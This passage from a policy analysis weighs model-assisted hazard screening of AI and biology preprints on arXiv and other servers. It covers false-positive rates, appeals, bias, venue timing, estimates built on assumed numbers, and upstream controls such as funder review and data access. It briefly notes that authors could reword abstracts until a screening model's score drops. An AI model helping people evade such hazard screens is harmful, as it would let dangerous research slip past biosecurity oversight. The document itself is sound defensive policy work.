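A weaker version would avoid most of these problems. A flag from another server could trigger a hold and a fresh review by arXiv's own expert, who could then post the paper. Authors would lose days instead of months, and the expert reviewing a hazardous paper would still know that there was a concern. The servers would have to recognize the paper when it arrived. A digital fingerprint of the file would reveal nothing about its contents, but it would no longer match if the authors changed a word, so the servers would probably have to share titles and authors' names in confidence.

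Neither version covers personal websites, code repositories or smaller servers. Smith and Sandbrink cite an analysis which found that 68 percent of preprint servers did some screening before posting. They recognized that authors have little reason to choose a strict server, and expected that funders, institutions and perhaps journals would have to push authors to do so. That might work for university biologists, who depend on grants, but it would have much less effect on an AI company that pays for its own research.

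They also suggested that servers require authors to declare that their work has no dual-use potential, and reject papers without this declaration. This would take little effort, but it favors authors who tick the box without thinking over those who admit a doubt. Sharma and colleagues propose structured checkboxes that filters can read without an editor acting as gatekeeper. The four rubric lines would work as checkboxes, and a "yes" could send the paper straight to an expert without counting against the author.

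### How the screen could go wrong

Refusing a paper can draw attention to it, especially when a company has already publicized the result, because a missing preprint then suggests that someone thought the details were dangerous. Before refusing such a paper, the expert should consider whether the refusal would attract more interest than the paper would. The expert should also word the written reasons carefully. Smith and Sandbrink note that in biosecurity review of planned experiments, an argument against doing the research can show how to misuse it.

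Someone who stole the list of flagged papers could use it to find hazardous ones. On the assumed numbers, one paper in 5,000 in arXiv's ordinary queue would be hazardous, compared with one in seven flagged papers at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. A more accurate screen would make the list more useful to a thief. The model's explanations add to the risk. The bioRxiv study prompted its model to give a line or two of evidence with each score, and for a hazardous paper that evidence would point to the dangerous part. arXiv should give only a few people access, keep the files on its own machines, and delete the explanations once the expert has decided.

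Authors could also try to evade the model. Sharma and colleagues released their prompts and rubrics, so other researchers can check the work, but an author can also reword an abstract until its score drops. arXiv could publish its hazard definitions so that authors know the rules, and keep the exact prompt and threshold private.

Appeals would need new people, because arXiv's appellate moderators can judge whether a paper belongs in astrophysics but not whether an expert has overestimated the danger of a toxin-design tool. If the experts wrongly refused 5 percent of the harmless papers they read, about a dozen authors a month would have good grounds for appeal at 250 false flags a month, and one or two at 25. A panel member who had not seen the first decision could hear these appeals, and authors would need to know which section caused the concern to answer it.

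Some authors would bear much more of the burden than others. "Influenza A virus" is on the word list used for bioRxiv, so almost every paper from a flu laboratory would go through the extra check. So would most papers by security researchers under a rule based on categories. arXiv could ease the burden a little by not counting hazard holds toward its limit on active submissions.

Experts may also trust a famous laboratory more than an unknown one. The model in the bioRxiv study scored only titles and abstracts, so it couldn't favor an institution directly, and arXiv could also hide authors' names from the expert. Hiding names would work less well for papers on well-known AI models, whose makers are obvious from the text. arXiv could check for bias by comparing how long it holds papers from different countries and kinds of institution, and how often it refuses them. With only a few refusals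 a month, arXiv would need years to detect any but the largest differences in refusal rates, so the length of holds would be more useful at first.

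## Whether outside screening would catch what internal review missed

A hazard screen on arXiv is worth doing only if it stops papers that the authors' own colleagues have let through. To do that, arXiv, like any other venue, would have to receive the paper before it is public, recognize the hazard, and refuse the paper in a way that keeps it from appearing elsewhere.

### Who sees a paper first

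In machine learning, papers often appear on arXiv before any referee has judged them. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (Wang et al., 2021) compared the titles of ICLR conference submissions from 2017 to 2020 with those on arXiv and found 1,158 papers on both. Authors had posted 948 of these, or 82 percent, before the conference announced its decisions. The share for 2020 alone was 91 percent, which is probably too high because the team stopped collecting data that February and would have missed papers posted later. Without 2020, the share is 76 percent.

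That count leaves out submissions that never went to arXiv. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, found arXiv versions of about half the papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025 (14,012 of roughly 28,000). If four-fifths of those were posted before the decision, about 40 percent of all ICLR submissions were public by then. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) gives somewhat higher figures for ICML 2023, where authors had posted over 25 percent of submissions before the submission deadline and over 50 percent before they received their reviews. These percentages may cover only the submissions in the study's sample, since it examines how well authors rank their own papers.

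In computer security, by contrast, *TopVenues* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) found that 29.2 percent of the papers published at the four top conferences in 2024 and 2025 were also arXiv preprints, typically posted five months before publication. The other 70 percent or so apparently reached the conference's referees without appearing on arXiv first. A security conference could therefore stop a paper on a hacking tool before it became public, whereas NeurIPS would receive it too late. But this works only if the paper is submitted to a security conference, and people who build AI hacking agents may well follow the habits of machine learning researchers.

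Those habits are shifting toward earlier posting. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, interviewed 15 academics who work on AI or on how people use computers. Nine called preprinting a norm in their community. One, who works on language technology, said his field used to post papers after acceptance, but authors can now post at any time because the ACL conferences dropped their anonymity period, which had restricted posting. The interviewees' motives included fear that someone else would publish first and pressure to have work to show at annual reviews. The sample is small, and seven of the 15 were doctoral students. But researchers with those motives will probably resent even a five-day hold, and some will look for a way around it.

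A sizable minority of preprints never get any outside screening beyond the server's. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77 percent of computer-science preprints on arXiv eventually appear in a peer-reviewed venue, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites one of up to 66 percent. These estimates imply that roughly a quarter to a third never do. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* also traced 921 preprints cited in public comments on AI rules. Only 401 of them (43.5 percent) had since passed peer review, although many of the others were recent and may still do so.

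### Papers that no venue sees

In October 2026 OpenAI self-published 722 mathematics manuscripts, all written by an unreleased model. Proofs are unlikely to hurt anyone, but a company could publish a hazardous manuscript in the same way. arXiv's rules can do little to restrain a company with its own website. Under arXiv's current cap of two papers a month, one person would need 30 years to submit as many papers as OpenAI published.

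Some participants in the National Academies workshop pointed out that industry researchers have limited reasons to publish in traditional journals and more freedom in how they release their work. These researchers usually have some oversight inside the company, so a paper on the company's own site gets only internal review.

Code and model weights often take the same route. Workshop participants disagreed about how much that adds to the danger. Some called code-hosting sites "viral" because anyone can copy a project and build on it, whereas journal articles spread more slowly. Others replied that much of the code there is messy and hard to run. One participant worried more about packages that bundle a program with everything it needs, because a reader can run them without much skill (National Academies). A server that checks only the manuscript can approve harmless text that links to a dangerous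 file, and the authors can add to that file after approval.

### What an outsider can recognize

Outside screeners' clearest advantage is that they don't work for the authors' employer. Sean Ekins, whose company's model proposed the 40,000 toxic molecules, told the workshop that he had no training in dual use and made no assessment of benefits and risks. "I own my own company, so I am the oversight," he said. The article also went online unintentionally, despite earlier reviews and efforts to censor it, and stayed freely available for a month. People then contacted him wanting to use the technology to design chemical weapons, and he refused. Ekins said he would probably not have published the work had he foreseen the consequences (National Academies). An independent reader with no knowledge of chemistry could have helped by asking him beforehand who might get in touch.

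An alert editor can respond to a possible hazard even without a specific policy. Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described how *Science* handled submitted work on gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. The editor, Barbara Jasny, was worried but had no specific policy to guide her, so she consulted several experts, including federal law enforcement, and limited what the journal published. An editor at *Nature* went through a similar process with work on yeast that makes opiates and decided not to limit anything. Both editors had time and people to call, which arXiv's moderators mostly lack.

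Outside screeners also see papers from many laboratories. Workshop participants worried about findings that are harmless separately but dangerous together. If one study shows how to get from A to B and a new one shows how to get from B to C, someone has to check whether getting from A to C is dangerous. A company's reviewers are likely to consider only their own paper, while arXiv receives both. For now, this advantage is only potential, because a rubric that scores one manuscript at a time would also miss the combination. To catch it, arXiv would have to compare each flagged paper with what is already public, which would be a research project in itself.

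Outside screeners, however, know less than the authors about what a method can do. Few have any background in security, and they have hours to review a paper when internal reviewers may have had weeks. Michael Imperiale, a founding member of the US biosecurity advisory board, said that most people who do this kind of review don't really know what the concerns are. He said that before joining the board he, like most biologists, had never heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

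Authors' knowledge also has limits. The protein model AlphaFold was built to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Other people later ran the process backward to find sequences for proteins that would do a chosen job. One participant cited this as an example of a capability that a tool's designers could not have anticipated. No screen at the time of posting would have flagged that use.

arXiv may already be looking for hazards in a small way. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told the workshop that arXiv uses AI to identify research that could be concerning, though it probably has fewer resources than the large teams searching for weaknesses to exploit. His remark is a rare public sign of such a check. The proceedings don't explain what counts as concerning, and none of arXiv's published grounds for refusal covers what the software might find.

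The hazardous papers that internal review misses are harder to recognize than hazardous papers in general. Suppose laboratories write 200 hazardous papers, half of them obvious and half subtle, and internal reviewers stop 90 of the obvious ones and 20 of the subtle ones. An outside screen that recognizes 90 percent of obvious hazards and 40 percent of subtle ones would recognize 130 of the full 200, or 65 percent. But only 10 obvious papers and 80 subtle ones would reach it, and it would recognize 41 of those 90, or 46 percent. Tests on well-known hazardous papers would not reveal this drop.

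The example assumes that everyone has internal review. If nobody had checked the 200 papers, all of them would reach the outside screen, which would catch 130. Outside screening therefore helps most with papers from places like Ekins's company or a university group with only a supervisor's approval. It also helps when a company's reviewers saw the danger but their managers published anyway. It helps least when careful insiders have read a paper and misjudged it, because an outside screener with half an hour will usually misjudge it too.

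### Why the most permissive venue decides

A hazardous paper becomes public if any one venue accepts it. If five servers each independently refused 80 percent of hazardous papers, about two-thirds of those submitted to all five would still be posted somewhere, since the chance that all five refuse a paper is 33 percent. Authors can also skip the servers and post a paper on their own website, which has no outside screening.

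So the share of refused papers that stay unpublished depends more on the authors than on the venue. Some will accept that they made a mistake and drop the paper or cut the dangerous part. Others will be angry and immediately post it elsewhere. Feilim Mac Gabhann of *PLOS Computational Biology* made a related point at the workshop: researchers who understand the risks may be less inclined to try another outlet after a refusal. A refusal with a clear, private explanation should therefore work better than arXiv's usual refusal without one.

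A refusal might still help if the paper ends up on an obscure page, where fewer people will find it, but that protection is getting weaker. Some participants warned that obscure information can pose more risk when it becomes easy to find, particularly once AI systems can gather scattered material for anyone who asks.

### Five papers at four venues

The table shows how the checks described so far apply to three real papers and, in the last two rows, two typical kinds of paper. Where no public record shows that a paper went to a venue, the entry gives the likely result under that venue's rules.

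| Paper | arXiv | bioRxiv | Machine-learning conference | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-redesigned toxic proteins (2025) | No ground for refusal | Posted the 2024 preprint, which left out the sequences and code | Might flag it, but would need a biosecurity expert | *Science* obtained more detail and accepted tiered access |
| AI-proposed toxic molecules (2022) | No ground for refusal | Would decline it as a comment article, not as a hazard | Might ask for a discussion of misuse | Published without the list of new molecules |
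| AI-designed phage genomes (2025) | No ground for refusal | Posted it | Would see it after the preprint | Could edit only its own version |
| An AI agent that finds and exploits software flaws | No ground for refusal | Out of scope | Best placed to recognize it, often after the preprint | Policy may not mention cyberattacks |
| A much cheaper way to train large models | No ground for refusal | Out of scope | Would probably welcome it | Would publish in full |

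In the first two cases, the authors made the main decision to withhold something before any venue was involved, so outside screening had little to catch. bioRxiv received two of the five papers, the preprints on redesigned proteins and phage genomes, and posted both. That was probably right, since the protein preprint left out the sequences and code, and the phages infect only bacteria.

The mismatch between a venue's expertise and the timing of its review is largest for the hacking agent. Conference reviewers would understand the tool better than anyone else in the table, but many would first see it after the code was public. No check stops the cheaper training method.

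### An estimate with assumed numbers

Nobody has counted hazardous AI papers, so all the figures in this example are assumptions. Of 100 hazardous papers that have passed internal review, 90 go first to arXiv, 3 to bioRxiv and 7 to their authors' own sites. bioRxiv recognizes half of the hazardous papers it receives, arXiv recognizes none, and 80 percent of the papers a server stops stay unpublished.

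The number of papers a venue catches is the number it receives, times the share it recognizes as hazardous, times the share of those that stay unpublished. For bioRxiv, that is 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. Existing outside screening would then catch about 1 paper in 100.

If arXiv added a screen that recognized 60 percent of hazards, it would catch 43.2 papers (90 × 0.6 × 0.8). Adding bioRxiv's 1.2 brings the total to about 44. Perfect screening at bioRxiv instead would raise the total only from 1 to 2, because so few of these papers go there. The next table changes the assumptions one at a time, except in its last row.

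| Assumptions | Papers caught out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No hazard screen on arXiv | 1 |
| arXiv's existing software already recognizes 10% | 8 |
| New arXiv screen recognizes 30% | 23 |
| New arXiv screen recognizes 60% | 44 |
| New arXiv screen recognizes every hazard | 73 |
| 60% recognized, but only 40% of stopped papers stay unpublished | 22 |
| 60% recognized, but 30 of the 90 authors switch to their own site | 30 |
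| 60% recognized, but 40 of the 90 papers go to a conference first, and it recognizes one in ten | 28 |
| 30% recognized, 40% stay unpublished, and 30 authors switch | 8 |

Halving either the recognition rate or the share that stay unpublished cuts the estimate by about half. The least certain input is probably the assumption that 80 percent of refused authors give up or cut the hazard. That seems reasonable for academics who had not thought about misuse, but optimistic for a company that has already announced its result.

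The assumption that 90 papers go first to arXiv may also be too high, since about 40 or 50 percent of submissions to large conferences seem to be public before the decision. The figure is more plausible for company laboratories, which tend to want to release the paper with the model. The screen itself would cause the switch to authors' own sites, and the first to leave arXiv would be the authors most likely to expect a refusal, whose papers the screen is meant to catch.

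Even the rate in the last row is better than 1 in 100. Whether catching 8 papers justifies the false flags and delays depends on how much harm those 8 would have done, which the estimate doesn't measure. A single paper that helps someone start an epidemic would do more harm than a great many broken chatbots.

### The case for screening at the servers

Supporters of server screening can point to the first column of the five-paper table. Researchers can submit nearly all kinds of AI paper to arXiv, which looks at them before announcement but currently has no published ground for stopping a dangerous one. Adding a hazard screen there would change the estimated total more than any other single change. The screen would need a small panel and some software, and would affect very few authors.

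Several workshop participants described a tiered review in which most research passes quickly, but a "yes" to a key question, such as whether the work could make a pathogen more virulent, leads to a closer look. In such a system, arXiv would be one layer among several. Imperiale called this arrangement a "Swiss cheese" approach, in which each slice has holes but a hazard has to get through all of them.

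Internal reviewers, a language model and an expert on a tight schedule are all likely to miss a hazard that nobody has seen before, so adding a third layer of review helps less than multiplying their separate error rates would suggest. Authors can also avoid outside screening altogether by publishing on their own websites. Supporters of screening reasonably reply that a company that skips arXiv loses readers, citations and some credibility, so many authors would rather accept a short hold, though nobody knows how many.

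### The case for leaving servers open

Sigurðsson, who runs a server, made a strong case against restriction at the workshop. He accepted that limits on access are sometimes necessary but thought them usually futile, because science and technology move so fast that restrictions tend to delay the use of information without preventing it. He also thought it may sometimes be safer to leave a hazardous paper online, because copies last forever and removing it draws attention to what the server wanted to hide.

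Screening also causes problems for people who mean well. Alex John London, who co-chaired the workshop, thought that only a small portion of computational biology raises clear dual-use concerns, and any screen will bother far more innocent authors than dangerous ones. Oye pointed out that editors and biosafety officers need to understand a new technology to judge it, so restricting knowledge can leave them less able to do their jobs.

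Taking a paper down draws attention to it, which is a reason to avoid takedowns and to check papers before announcement. A submission that arXiv holds before announcement has no public page whose removal people could notice.

The objection that screening is futile is harder to answer. Delaying a paper is very useful when somebody can use the time, as the DNA-screening companies did. One participant noted that slowing harmful uses could give work on countermeasures a head start. But delaying a general method that five other groups are about to publish achieves nothing, and an expert should let such a paper through.

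Imperiale went further and questioned whether openness should remain the default. Dangerous biology now takes less money and fewer rare skills than it did decades ago, so a balance of risks and benefits that made sense then may no longer do so. Another participant pointed out that only a decision to withhold can be revisited, which seems decisive for the worst cases. Applied to every paper with a conceivable misuse, that argument would justify withholding too many papers. One participant's rule that the strongest measures should cover only the most serious threats is a sensible limit.

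### Moving the check upstream

Many workshop participants thought both camps were focused on the wrong stage. Imperiale called the publication stage "way too late", and Valda Vinson of *Science* also wanted risk analysis to start earlier. After an earlier check, researchers can still change the project, for instance by dropping an experiment or leaving out some training data.

Funders could do the outside screening. NTI leads the Bio Funders Compact, launched in 2024, whose members agree to include biosecurity reviews in their funding decisions. The founding signatories include the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. Jamie Yassif of NTI said that the reviews can catch risks before the research happens, especially outside the United States, and that the founders increasingly apply the idea to AI models.

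But Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory doubted that government funders have the motivation or expertise to do this alone, and expected them to turn to research institutions for advice. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy that funds and builds biological AI models, said funders are less able to analyze risks than the researchers who know the work. His organization had trouble finding guidance on when to release its models, and wrote a risk framework with help from outside experts.

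Institutions could screen research for hazards much as they already review research on human subjects. Participants discussed registering computational projects in advance, with a light risk assessment even for the safest. Lawrence Livermore is already extending its dual-use reviews to computational research, although Brase said it still lacks the tools and policies to decide consistently what to release. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), which describes a decision toolkit from the research organization RAND, responds to a similar complaint that institutions lack clear guidance. Jennifer Gibson of the data repository Dryad warned against leaving individual researchers to design such a system, which seems right, since they have the most to lose if their work is judged hazardous.

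Controlling access to data is the upstream option that depends least on anyone's judgment of a manuscript. In 2026 researchers proposed graded controls on biological data, with tighter access to data that are more useful for building dangerous capabilities. A year earlier, workshop participants had noted that managed access could secure data as well as models, and had called the curation of large data sets on worrying traits a critical point of control.

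Restricting access to hazardous data has an advantage over every kind of screening. A developer who can't get the data builds a weaker model, and it stays weaker whether the paper appears on arXiv, in *Nature*, or on a blog, so the outcome no longer depends on the most permissive venue. Restricting access would also cover the virology data that some developers left out of training but that stayed on the web.

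Access controls can't retrieve data that people have already downloaded, so they would help most with data from new and unusually informative experiments. They would also slow vaccine research if the committees that grant access were slow or favored famous institutions. They have no obvious equivalent outside biology. A hacking agent can be built from ordinary code and public descriptions of past flaws, which defenders use every day, and a cheaper training method may not depend on any special data.

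An AI company that pays for its own research, trains on public code and publishes on its own site would face none of these earlier checks. It has no grant that a funder could withhold, and no university committee reviews its plans. If such a company built a hacking agent, arXiv's screening would be the closest thing to an outside check, and the company could avoid it by not posting there.
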